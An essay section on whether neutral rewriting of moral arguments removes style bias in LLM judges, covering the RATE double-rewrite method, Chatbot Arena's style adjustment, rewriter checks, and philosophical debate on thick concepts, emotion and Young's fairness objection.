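Rewriting should remove the advantage of one author's style, but the judge may favor the new style. El Baff and colleagues had GPT-4 and Mistral's Mixtral play a liberal or a conservative and choose among each original argument and its two rewrites. The five human evaluators made the same choice.

| Evaluator | Chose ChatGPT's rewrite | Chose Llama 2's rewrite | Chose the original |
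| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 as a liberal | 53% | 44% | 2% |
| GPT-4 as a conservative | 50% | 45% | 6% |
| Mixtral as a liberal | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Mixtral as a conservative | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Three liberals | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| Two conservatives | 39% | 58% | 3% |

GPT-4 almost never chose the human originals. People rarely chose them either, and the originals were arguments that had failed to persuade, so this result doesn't prove a bias towards machine prose. It does show that comparing a rewritten argument with an untouched one would be unfair. If a rewriter skipped one argument because it already looked neutral, the other author could gain an advantage from the rewriting alone.

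GPT-4 slightly preferred the rewrites by ChatGPT, which comes from the same company, while Mixtral preferred Llama 2's. This could mean that judges favour text from related models, but the three liberals had nearly the same preference as GPT-4, so ChatGPT may have written better versions for liberals. Mahbub and Feng's self-preference experiments are stronger evidence that some judges favour their own answers, although *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that much of the apparent effect disappears after correcting for hard questions.

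If a judge likes the rewriting model's style, neither argument gains an advantage as long as both have that style to the same degree. Ordinary rewriting probably doesn't achieve this. Sourati and colleagues measured how much texts varied in the complexity of their writing before and after rewriting. In the strongest case among their main results, Llama 3 cut the variance among Reddit stories by about half, from 0.0091 to 0.0045. When prompted to correct grammar, the same model left scientific abstracts at least as varied as before. A prompt has to specify the target style closely for both arguments to end up with it equally.

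### When the rewriter is also the judge

Using the same model to rewrite and judge the arguments might seem to solve the problem of house style, since both arguments would be in the judge's own prose. Any preference for that prose would raise both scores by about the same amount and largely cancel out in a comparison.

A bias toward one side doesn't cancel in the same way. Suppose Ruth's argument for presumed consent deserves 6 points, Martin's argument against it deserves 7, and the model that rewrites and judges them is mildly biased toward presumed consent. Its rewrite makes one of Ruth's reasons clearer than she did, which adds 0.6 points to her score. When judging, it overrates the plausibility of her conclusion and adds another 0.6. Ruth wins by 7.2 to 7, although either error alone would have left Martin ahead by 7 to 6.6.

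With a different judge, the second error might be absent or favour Martin. But two models can share a bias, so a different judge may still make the same error. Vijay and colleagues listed the 20 words most typical of each model's pro-Democratic summaries and the 20 most typical of its pro-Republican ones. On average, two models shared about 40% of the Democratic words and 37% of the Republican ones. This shows that the models associated similar language with each party, but not that they favoured the same party.

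The risk is greater if the model also wrote one of the arguments. Its own text is already close to its house style, so it has far less to change there, and fewer chances to make a mistake, than in the competitor's text. Mahbub and Feng found that self-preference grew after a judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, which is a reason to take this risk seriously, even though their judge did not rewrite its own answer.

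A model also isn't necessarily good at noticing bias in text from its own family. Huang and colleagues had the largest Gemma, Llama and Qwen models compare summaries from their own families and choose the fairest. Llama's choices improved one of the five fairness measures and left the others about the same. Qwen's choices made almost no difference, and Gemma's made most of the measures worse. Huang and colleagues suspect that Gemma did badly because its largest model was much smaller than the other two. They did not test judges from other families on the same summaries, so the result doesn't show whether those judges would have chosen better.

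## Can the errors of rewriting be measured and corrected?

A rewriter's mistakes would matter less if someone could measure and allow for them. In *RATE* (2025), Reber, Richardson and colleagues propose a partial solution, a way to estimate how much a scoring model responds to an attribute of a text, such as positive sentiment, even when the rewriter also changes other things. They developed it for reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, but the calculation would work for any judge that gives scores.

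An off-target change is one that nobody asked the rewriter to make. For example, *VoirDire* (2026), a study of how to combine the verdicts of several model judges, reuses GPT-4 rewrites meant to add formatting or references, and notes that they can also rephrase or expand the answer.

### Rewriting twice

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a judge gives emotional arguments higher scores. Comparing the average scores of emotional and neutral arguments could mislead her, because the emotional ones might also contain more typos. She could instead have a model rewrite each emotional argument neutrally and compare the scores of the two versions. But the model might also correct the typos, and the difference in scores would then reflect both emotion and spelling.

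RATE rewrites the text a second time, back to its original tone, and compares the two rewrites with each other. Let R be the judge's score. For an argument that starts out emotional, the estimated effect of emotion is

R(neutral rewrite made emotional again) − R(neutral rewrite)

For an argument that starts out neutral, it is

R(emotional rewrite) − R(emotional rewrite made neutral again)

Neither formula uses the original text's score, so the comparison is only between rewritten texts. RATE averages the results within each group, then combines the two averages, weighted by group size.

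In an invented example, a judge gives an emotional argument 5 points. A neutral counterpart that differed only in emotion would score 4, but nobody has that text. Rewriting any text adds 2 points by tidying its prose.

| Text | Prose | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional original | untidy | 5 |
| True neutral counterpart (unavailable) | untidy | 4 |
| Neutral rewrite | tidy | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Neutral rewrite made emotional again | tidy | 5 + 2 = 7 |

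The true effect of emotion is 5 − 4 = +1. One rewrite gives 5 − 6 = −1, so the judge wrongly appears to penalise emotion. Two rewrites give 7 − 6 = +1.

### What RATE assumes

The method assumes that off-target changes don't depend on the direction of rewriting. Suppose rewriting towards emotion also adds a vivid piece of evidence that raises the score by 1.5 points. The last text in the table then scores 8.5, and the estimate becomes 8.5 − 6 = 2.5. The researcher would conclude that the judge is strongly biased towards emotion, when most of the difference came from evidence that a judge ought to reward.

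One published rewrite reversed an answer's claim as well as its tone. The original answer listed what a degree in criminal justice and human services enables people to do. GPT-4o, asked to make the sentiment negative, wrote about what the degree is unable to do. A reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. The estimated effect of sentiment is 0.070, the difference between the two rewrites' scores, but some of that may be because the reward model gives false statements lower scores.

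Comparing how well a rewriter adds a feature with how well it removes it can give some warning of this. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two models rate both kinds of rewrite, from 1 to 10, on how well they make the change while leaving the rest of the answer alone. If one kind scored much better than the other, RATE's estimates for that feature would be doubtful.

RATE also assumes that off-target changes have an additive effect on the score, meaning that tidiness adds as many points to emotional prose as to neutral prose. If tidiness added 2 points to neutral prose but only half a point to emotional prose, the final text would score 5.5 and the estimate would be 5.5 − 6 = −0.5. That is the correct effect of emotion in tidy prose, but the original was untidy, and in untidy prose the effect was +1.

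The proof also assumes that the off-target features of each rewrite are a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the changes must not build up from one rewrite to the next. If the second rewrite tidied the prose further and gained another 2 points, the final text would score 9 and the estimate would be 3. Such a build-up is a reasonable worry, because the rewrites by Ziegenbein and colleagues' model drifted further from the originals over repeated rounds.

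If the assumptions hold, the estimate is right on average, and its typical error halves when the number of texts quadruples. Reber and colleagues say the method is sure to work under these assumptions, but they don't claim that rewriters usually meet them.

### Testing the method

Testing which method gives the right answer requires a case where the answer is already known. Reber and colleagues created one by adding typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and leaving the other reviews unchanged. A review's first letter should not affect a reward model's score, so the true effect of starting with a vowel was close to zero.

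One review started with a vowel, had typos in 30% of its words, and scored −7.6. GPT-4o was told to change only the opening, so that the review no longer started with a vowel, but it also corrected the typos, and the rewrite scored −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Starting with a vowel seems to lower the score by 2 points if the original is compared with the first rewrite, but has no effect if the two rewrites are compared.

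In two similar experiments, the researchers increased the correlation between the attribute they were measuring and something else in the texts. A good estimate should have stayed the same as the correlation rose.

| Attribute and scoring model | Expected effect | Comparing averages | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting with a vowel, reward model | About zero | Increasingly negative | Increasingly negative | Near zero |
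| Length, sentiment classifier | About zero | Changed greatly | Near zero, but increasingly negative | Near zero |
| Helpfulness, reward model | Positive, size unknown | Increased | Nearly constant | Nearly constant, and slightly steadier |

Comparing averages did badly in all three experiments. The case for a second rewrite is strongest in the typo experiment and much weaker in the other two, where a single rewrite was already close. The experiments also somewhat favor RATE, because GPT-4o corrects typos when rewriting in either direction. None of them deliberately introduced an off-target change that occurred in only one direction, which is the failure that matters most for arguments.

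The choice of method also made a large difference with leading reward models, where comparing averages gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. The researchers suggest that the models' apparent preference for long answers may mostly come from how people had measured it. RATE is also cheap, as rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### An average is not a corrected score

RATE estimates the average effect of a style on a judge, so it can show whether neutral rewriting is worthwhile. If emotion hardly affects a judge's scores, removing it risks distorting the content for little benefit. The most relevant average is for texts that start out emotional, since a neutral rewriter would change those. Reber and colleagues report this average separately and warn that it can differ a lot from the average for neutral texts.

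But subtracting the average effect cannot correct a single argument's score. Suppose emotion adds 3 points to half of the arguments and takes 1 point from the other half, so the average effect is +1. Subtracting 1 from every emotional argument would leave the first half 2 points too high and the second half 2 points too low. Chen and Eger's results suggest this is a realistic problem, because emotion made some arguments more convincing and others less.

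Researchers could also use the same texts to estimate the rewriter's average error. In the worked example, the original scored 5 and the text that had returned to its original tone scored 7, so the rewriter's off-target changes added 2 points. Reber and colleagues make this comparison only to show that such changes occur, but researchers could also use it to compare the two sides of a debate. If the round trip raised the scores of 200 arguments for presumed consent by an average of 2.0 points, and those of 200 arguments against it by 1.4, the rewriter's errors would favor supporters by 0.6 points. This difference would be an estimate of the differential error in the score decomposition.

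Some of that 0.6 might be fair, for example if the supporters' originals had more typos and had lost points for them. The result would also be distorted if the second rewrite didn't restore the original amount of emotion, for example if it made the text more emotional than the original. Even a perfect estimate would describe the average debate, and the rewriter could have made the opposite error in the one being judged.

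### Checks for a single comparison

Someone with only two arguments can't compute averages, but can still test whether the verdict depends on the rewriting. Each of these checks detects a different problem.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use rewriters from several model families | A verdict that depends on one rewriter's habits | Biases that the families share |
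| Judge the originals as well as the rewrites | A verdict that depends on the rewriting | Which of the verdicts is right |
| Rewrite texts that are already neutral | Errors the rewriter makes when it has nothing to do | Errors that only emotive texts provoke |
| Swap the sides that two rewriters handle | One rewriter being more generous than the other | A preference for one side that both share |
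| Ask the authors to approve the rewrites | Missing reasons and weakened claims | Improvements that the authors like |

The simplest check is to use several rewriters. If the same argument wins with rewrites from models made by three different companies, one model's habitual phrasing probably didn't decide the contest. If it wins with two and loses with the third, its lead is probably no larger than the rewriting errors, and the two-to-one majority is weak evidence. The judge should stay the same throughout, or nobody will know whether the rewriter or the judge changed the result.

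Judging the originals needs a control, because a judge may score the same text differently the second time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) includes one in a test of the 24 texts for which the gap between two Gemma judges' scores was furthest from the average gap. Both judges scored each text three times in its original form, in a shorter version, and in a version of about the same length without hedges or rhetorical emphasis. For the unaltered texts, the new gaps had a correlation of 0.93 with the old ones.

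Removing the hedges and emphasis changed the gap by 0.04 standard deviations, which was within the margin of error. Without the unaltered texts, a real absence of change would have been hard to distinguish from noisy scores. Both judges could have raised or lowered their scores together, so the result doesn't show that neutral wording has no effect on scores.

If a judge is otherwise consistent but its verdict on two arguments changes after they are rewritten, the rewriting caused the change. It may have removed a source of bias or dropped a reason. Checking whether each original and its rewrite entail each other can help to determine which happened.

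One way to measure a rewriter's errors is to have it rewrite text that is already neutral. There is nothing to remove, so any change in the score is an error. A rewriter may make unnecessary changes when the attribute it is supposed to change is missing. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, a chatbot responds to a question about folding clothes by asking whether the person wants them all the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites that changed the sentiment, the response asked about clothes that were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square".

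Several placebo texts are better than one, because the spread of the score changes matters more than their average. If rewriting raises every placebo's score by 0.8 points, the gain cancels when the judge compares two rewrites. If it leaves some scores unchanged and raises others by 1.6, rewriting alone could easily produce a half-point lead. The placebos should resemble the arguments in length and subject.

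Swapping is useful when each side has a different rewriter, perhaps because the organisers don't want anyone who has read one argument to rewrite the other. Suppose A deserves 6 points and B deserves 6.5, and the first rewriter raises the score of anything it rewrites by one point, while the second leaves scores unchanged.

| Who rewrites what | A's score | B's score | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
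| First rewriter handles A, second handles B | 7 | 6.5 | A |
| First rewriter handles B, second handles A | 6 | 7.5 | B |
| Average of the two | 6.5 | 7 | B |

Averaging restores B's half-point lead, but it would not help if both rewriters favoured A's side. If each added a further 0.6 points whenever it rewrote A, A's average would rise to 7.1 and A would win.

People who wrote an argument can often spot damage from rewriting that outsiders miss or disagree about. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) asked annotators whether claims kept their meaning after a model had rewritten them, in some cases as if polishing academic text. The annotators agreed that changes of meaning were uncommon, and judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the originals. But they agreed little about which claims had changed, scoring only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement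 and 1 is perfect.

An author has no motive to complain when the rewriter improves one of their reasons, but the opposing author does. Each author could therefore also compare the other's original with its rewrite and point out anything new. This would not spoil the blinding, since neither author is the judge. The rewriter should then remove only what the original doesn't support, because an opponent may also object to a reason simply for being good.

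The protocol should specify in advance what happens if the checks disagree. Otherwise, the organisers may be tempted to trust whichever rewriter produced the verdict they expected. Calling the contest undecided is an acceptable outcome. None of these checks measures how often a rewriter repairs or hides bad reasoning. Measuring that would require something like the planted-flaw test.

### Adjusting for style without rewriting

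Public leaderboards of language models leave the texts alone and correct for style afterwards. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The basic ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength β and chooses the strengths that best predict the votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a post that LMSYS (2024) published when it ran the site, added terms for style:

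P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the estimated influence of that difference on the votes. The calculation estimates the models' strengths, β, together with these influences, so a model that wins only because it writes long answers gets a lower β than it would if style were ignored.

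The four features are an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each difference is a proportion of the total. For length, it is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

As a share of their combined length, answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or word fragments) differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Length had by far the most influence. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

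Arena still uses this method, and according to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been its default since May 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two later changes. In August 2025, the site stopped adjusting its search leaderboard by default, because style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, it began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and added terms for two biases it had found in them. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage when a model from the same organisation had written the earlier part of the conversation.

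A similar adjustment is possible for arguments. Suppose a judge prefers A to B 60% of the time, and the difference in their lengths is one standard deviation, with A being longer. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives length a coefficient of 0.24. A preference of 60% has log-odds of 0.41. Subtracting 0.24 leaves 0.17, which corresponds to a preference of about 54%, so length accounted for more than half of A's lead.

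The weak point in this calculation is the coefficient of 0.24, which comes from votes on chatbot answers. A model on a leaderboard competes in many contests against answers of many lengths, so the votes are enough to separate its strength from its style. An argument may compete in only one contest, and a single verdict is not enough to separate the two, so the coefficient has to come from other contests. Arena's trouble with search answers shows that a coefficient may not carry over even between two kinds of chatbot answer.

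### When adjustment fails and when rewriting fails

Adjusting for style fails when style and substance are correlated. An argument may be longer because it contains more reasons, and a correction for length would then take away points it deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a solution step by step could make an answer both longer and better.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. Users preferred slower answers, perhaps because they associated waiting with careful thought. But if slower answers really were more careful, the correction penalised the model for giving more careful answers.

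Choosing which features count as style is even harder for arguments. *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians compare models' answers to medical questions, adjusts for whether an answer contains citations. A citation can be merely stylistic in a chatbot's answer, but in an argument it may be the evidence. Rewriters must also choose what counts as style, but they can keep a citation that supports a premise and drop one that doesn't, while a statistical correction treats all citations alike.

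Adjustment also can't correct for a feature that nobody has measured. Arena's *sentiment control* extended the method to emojis and tone, using a model to label the tone of each answer. Neutral answers lost to those in every other tone except "negative", and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Ratings had therefore depended on tone before anyone adjusted for it, although the better answers might also have been the more cheerful ones. Sarcasm, rhythm and an impressive vocabulary could affect ratings too. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, warns that whatever preference for a model remains after adjustment "should not be read as pure skill".

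Adjustment, like the notes to the judge that Ji and colleagues tested, leaves the author's words unchanged but doesn't hide who wrote them. It suits a competition with thousands of verdicts on short texts, where a small average correction is useful and checking every rewrite would be impractical. Rewriting suits a contest between two arguments when people have time to check the rewrites, and it fails if they don't check them.

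The two approaches could also be combined. Votes alone can't distinguish a preference for length itself from a preference for the reasons that tend to come with it, and Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials to separate the two. RATE could estimate some of the same effects from controlled rewrites, and a leaderboard could use those estimates in place of coefficients from votes. This would work best for headings and bold type, which a simple program can remove without changing any words, and worst for length, because a rewriter can rarely double the length of an argument without adding to its content.

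## Should moral arguments be judged in neutral words?

The checks on a rewriter assume that someone can put an argument into neutral words without losing any of it. Philosophers have given reasons to doubt that even a perfect rewriter could do this for moral arguments. The case for trying runs as follows:

1. Whether a moral argument is sound (whether its premises are true and support its conclusion) does not depend on its prose.
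2. Prose influences judges.
3. Therefore, judges should read moral arguments without their original prose.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow unless we also assume that the influence of prose makes verdicts worse. Prose could improve a verdict, for example by making a judge notice a harm they would skim past in a dull text.

The claim that prose influences judges is the easiest to defend. Walton (2012), in *Appeals to emotion*, finds it plausible that emotional appeals and loyalties decide many political debates as much as dispassionate reasoning does. Walton and Macagno (2015), in *Emotive Language in Argumentation*, hold that everyone is susceptible to persuasive wording, which often works by redefining a term with an emotional slant. Chen and Eger's experiment offers some support, since about two in five rankings changed when the emotional tone did, though prose can influence judges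 without misleading them.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Frege's "cur" is easy to neutralise because "dog" refers to the same animals. Many moral words are harder to neutralise. In 1985 the philosopher Bernard Williams called ideas such as courage and brutality "thick concepts". Whether they apply depends on the facts, but they also typically give people reasons to act. "Good" and "wrong" are thin by comparison, because they evaluate something without describing it in much detail.

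Suppose that Leila, an invented author, writes about a youth prison:

> It was cruel of the prison to keep a boy of 16 alone in a cell for 40 days because he swore at a guard.

Some philosophers think that a word like "cruel" has a descriptive part and an evaluative part, which can in principle be separated. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, discusses a suggestion by the English philosopher R. M. Hare that seems to divide "cruel" into causing someone to suffer deeply and acting wrongly. A rewriter who followed it would write:

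> The prison made a 16-year-old boy suffer deeply by keeping him alone in a cell for 40 days because he swore at a guard, and this was wrong.

This is a weaker accusation against the prison than Leila's. A hospital that misreads a test and isolates a healthy boy for 40 days makes him suffer deeply and is wrong to do so, but it isn't cruel if the mistake was honest. Putnam's own examples also show that causing suffering is different from being cruel. Before anaesthesia, surgeons caused great pain but weren't normally cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person to ruin their talent may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain.

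The rewriter could add that the prison knew the boy was suffering and had no good reason to continue. That is closer to what "cruel" means, but "good reason" is another evaluation, and the rewriter found the addition by thinking about the meaning of "cruel". Putnam argues that nobody can state the descriptive part of that meaning without using "cruel" or a synonym.

The philosopher John McDowell gave a more general argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* illustrates with the word "chaste". If a neutral description settled which things are chaste, someone with no grasp of the sexual morality behind the word could learn the description and then apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell thinks this outsider would fail. Williams agreed, and held that even an anthropologist must at least imagine accepting a community's outlook to predict how its members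 will use such a word.

Simon Blackburn, by contrast, thinks there are only loaded words, which combine a description with an attitude that people can detach from it. These views lead to different predictions about Leila's sentence.

| View | Expected result of neutralising "cruel" |
| --- | --- |
| Hare's suggestion | A good enough description plus "wrong" makes the same claim |
| Blackburn | A good enough description keeps the factual claim and loses only Leila's attitude |
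| McDowell and Williams | A neutral description fits some acts that aren't cruel, or misses some that are |

The failed rewrite is some evidence for McDowell and Williams, but it doesn't settle the dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, a philosopher can hold that the parts are separable without claiming that any actual language can state them separately. Stephan Burton, for example, analyses "selfish" as roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The details that make an instance selfish aren't in the word's meaning. A similar analysis of "cruel" would separate the parts but still give a rewriter no general description to replace the word.

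Hare also conceded that neutral equivalents for such words are rare, although he thought them possible. A rewriter therefore faces much the same problem whichever side is right. A reasonable first test is whether the proposed substitute applies to exactly the same things as the author's word:

| Author's word | Proposed substitute | Case where they differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "kraut" | German | None |
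| "murder" | killing | Killing in self-defence |
| "cruel" | causing great pain | Surgery before anaesthesia |
| "brave" | not afraid to risk life and limb | Rashness |

A word that fails this test should normally stay. A word that passes may still contain a judgement that the argument needs. Suppose someone wants a city to ban an advertisement because it is lewd. "An overt sexual display" might apply to the same advertisements as "lewd", but many people would accept that description without seeing anything bad in it. As with Bentham's loaded names, the rewriter should state the judgement openly: the advertisement is bad because it is an overt sexual display. The contempt in "kraut" supports no conclusion worth stating, so the rewriter can usually remove it.

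Thick words also connect general principles to particular cases. Leila might continue, "Cruel punishments are never justified." The rewriter would have to keep "cruel" in both this sentence and her earlier one. If "causing deep suffering" replaced it in both, her principle would rule out a long prison term for a murderer, which she may think is fair. If it were replaced in only one, the principle would no longer clearly apply to the boy.

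It is therefore plausible that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on its insults, rhythm or ornament, but it probably does depend on some words that express disapproval. A judge moved by "cruel" may simply be responding to the accusation. Keeping the word is fair to the prison as long as the same rule applies to both sides, so if the governor argued that ending the punishment would be "reckless", he could keep that word too.

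### What emotion can tell a judge

Nussbaum, in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, argues that emotions are judgements that ascribe great importance to people and things a person doesn't fully control. She begins with the death of her mother, Betty Craven. On her account, grieving meant accepting that someone she deeply loved, who was central to her life, had died. "Betty Craven is dead" is a different proposition because it leaves out her mother's importance to her.

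Emotions, like judgements, can be mistaken. Nussbaum was angry with flight attendants for smiling while her mother was dying, but her anger faded when she considered that they had meant no offence. In a passage from her later book *Upheavals of Thought*, reprinted by Philosophy News, she calls emotions "part and parcel of the system of ethical reasoning". If she is right, a rewriter who removes all trace of an author's grief or anger may also remove a claim about what matters.

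A natural reply is that neutral text can still report the suffering and how much it matters. The sentence "Her mother, whom she loved deeply and who was central to her life, has died" contains no ornate language. Leila's rewriter could report that the boy stopped eating in the second week and flinched when his mother hugged him on his release.

Nussbaum offers a possible answer. She imagines telling nurses that she is fine even though someone she loves deeply has died, and argues that anyone who sincerely said this would not have fully accepted the death. A judge who stayed calm while reading about the boy might also have failed to take in what happened to him. But Nussbaum's example concerns her own loss, and she ties emotions to what matters in the life of the person who has them. It doesn't follow that a judge who has never met the boy must be upset to understand what happened to him.

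Philosophy Talk's *Emotions, Judgments, and Mattering* doubts that emotion and judgement are so closely connected, arguing that people can make any given judgement with or without an emotion. If so, a calm judge can reach the same judgement as a distressed one, as long as the rewritten text keeps the same information.

A note in Nussbaum's essay weakens the reply. She writes that many adult emotions don't fit the view that every way of seeing the world can be put into propositions, and that music, for example, has expressive power of its own. A plain report of 40 days in a cell might therefore leave out something about isolation that a good story would convey. Concrete details in plain words reduce this loss but may not eliminate it.

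Douglas Walton defended emotional appeals on different grounds in his 1992 book, *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, using 56 case studies to show that they are sometimes reasonable, sometimes weak and sometimes fallacious. In *A Normative Pragmatic Perspective on Appealing to Emotions in Argumentation*, Manolescu (2006) also holds that such appeals can be relevant and non-manipulative.

This is a defence of appeals to emotion, not of emotive wording. Curtis (2014) notes in *Emotive Language in Argumentation*, a review of Walton's later book with Macagno, that the 1992 book touched on emotional language only in passing. "The boy was 16 and had nobody to talk to for 40 days" appeals to pity in neutral words. A rewriter can keep that appeal and still delete "heartless" and "monstrous" if those words add no claim.

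Deigh raises a harder objection in *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, a review of Walton's 1992 book. He argues that describing wretched circumstances without feeling can mislead readers about how bad they are. Calling an endurable loss "a tragedy" misleads them in the opposite direction. On this view, emotive words are sometimes needed to describe a situation accurately.

Deigh also distinguishes inflated emotion from misplaced emotion, with the example of a lawyer who asks a court not to imprison his client. If the lawyer exaggerates the client's illness, he inflates the court's sympathy, but the illness is relevant because prison is harder on sick people. If he describes the hard lives of the client's ancestors, any sympathy this arouses is misplaced, because their lives have no bearing on the sentence.

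Neutral rewriting should help with the ancestors, since plain prose makes it easier to see that they are irrelevant. It does little about the exaggerated illness, because the rewriter has to keep the claim that the client is gravely ill, and the court has to check it. A rewriter who changed "gravely ill" to "has a medical condition" would create the understatement that Deigh warns about. The neutral register should therefore allow words like "gravely" and "terrible" when they state how serious something is.

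Walton and Deigh disagree about what makes an emotional appeal fallacious. Walton thinks it depends partly on the goals of the conversation, so the same appeal could be reasonable in a negotiation and fallacious in an inquiry. Deigh thinks a fallacy is a defect in the reasoning itself, whatever the setting. He adds that a politician who rallies supporters with popular sentiments may not be arguing at all. A rewriter can therefore cut emotional language that only rallies the author's side, but should keep an emotional appeal that serves as a reason, even a bad one.

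### Fairness to people who argue differently

The political theorist Iris Marion Young criticised the ideal of dispassionate debate as unfair. Scudder (2015) reports that Young and Lynn Sanders argue that limiting debate to rational argument favours people in power, including white men, and excludes groups that use emotional speech or rhetoric. Young wanted democratic debate to also include greeting, rhetoric and storytelling. According to Evergreen State College's *Rhetoric*, she valued rhetoric partly because it relates the speaker's position to the audience's.

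Suppose the boy's mother writes to the panel that will decide whether the prison may continue to isolate boys:

> They told me he was fine. Every Sunday I drove two hours and they sent me home from the gate. When he came out he flinched when I hugged him. You tell me what that place is for.

The governor writes:

> The prison should keep isolation as a punishment. It is a proportionate response to the abuse of staff. Assaults on guards fell from 12 to 7 in the year after we introduced it.

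A supporter of neutral rewriting can reply to Young that rewriting both letters removes the advantage the governor gets from his training. Sounding angry no longer puts the mother at a disadvantage to a governor who sounds official. She also doesn't have to learn to write like him, which she would have to do in a debate that ignored emotional speech.

Young's supporters could answer that the panel still hears only the governor's register. The rewriter would barely change his letter but would remove most of the voice from the mother's. Even if she won, she might conclude that officials listen to people like her only after their words have been rewritten, and that would harm her however accurate the verdict was.

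The governor may also keep some of his advantage in the verdict itself. His letter states a conclusion and supports it with a general claim and a figure. Hers ends with a challenge, and the rewriter has to decide whether it means that the prison harms boys, that it fails to reform them, or both. Her letter also needs more rewriting than his, so the rewriter is more likely to get something wrong.

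Training also teaches people to state their premises and answer objections, and a faithful rewriter can't do this for the mother. It might be fairer to ask both authors the same short questions before the rewriting starts, such as what they want the panel to decide and which facts support it. She could then explain that the refused visits made the isolation worse. Any improvement to her case would be her own, and the governor would have the same chance to improve his.

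The rewriter should also keep her story as evidence. The panel can check a specific claim such as "The prison refused his mother a visit every Sunday", but not "the family had concerns about contact". The panel also needs to know that the witness is the boy's mother, because she can compare how he behaves now with how he behaved before. Young's *Social Difference as a Political Resource* describes a version of deliberation that asks citizens to leave aside their local loyalties and particular affiliations. Removing every source cue could similarly hide the relationship that makes the mother's evidence useful.

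Researchers could test the reply to Young by giving trained and untrained writers the same reasons and asking each to write an argument. If the texts kept those reasons, neither group would deserve to win more often. Suppose judges preferred the trained writers 70% of the time in the originals and 55% in the rewrites. Rewriting would have cut the trained writers' lead over an even split from 20 percentage points to 5. If the figure stayed near 70%, either the advantage didn't come from the wording or the rewriter had damaged the untrained writers' arguments more than the trained writers'.

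### Style as evidence about the author

The reader of Hanson's who defended using an author's standing as a clue also treated style as one. Suppose 60% of careful authors and 30% of careless ones write precise prose, and a judge initially gives an author a 50% chance of being careful. Reading precise prose should raise that estimate to 67%, but a neutral rewrite hides this clue.

How much that matters depends on what the judge is deciding. An author's carefulness doesn't change how strong an argument is. If the governor's figures are too small to support his conclusion, they would be too small no matter who wrote the letter. A judge comparing the strength of two arguments, with time to follow the reasoning, should ignore style.

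A judge who has to decide what to believe can also use evidence about the author. If the panel can't check the governor's count of assaults, evidence that he is careful gives it some reason to trust the figure. Even then, the panel should ignore his prose if it mainly reflects his schooling or first language, or if someone else wrote the letter. A language model can also make a careless author's prose precise. If 60% of careless authors wrote precisely, the same share as careful authors, precise prose would leave the judge's estimate that the author is careful at 50%. The same reader of Hanson's admitted that relying on clues about the arguer makes people very vulnerable to tribalism.

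Direct evidence of competence is usually better than evidence from style. Deigh points out that scientists often attack the training or expertise of people they regard as quacks, and that these attacks can be sound. If an author's expertise matters, the organisers can state it, for example by telling the panel that a prison doctor wrote the letter or that a figure comes from the prison's incident log. This tells the panel something about the source, but less than a name would.

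Moral arguments often combine factual premises with moral ones, and an argument's style is better evidence for the factual premises than for the moral ones. The governor's precise prose might give the panel some reason to trust his figures on assaults, but it gives them hardly any reason to accept that 40 days of isolation is a proportionate punishment for swearing.
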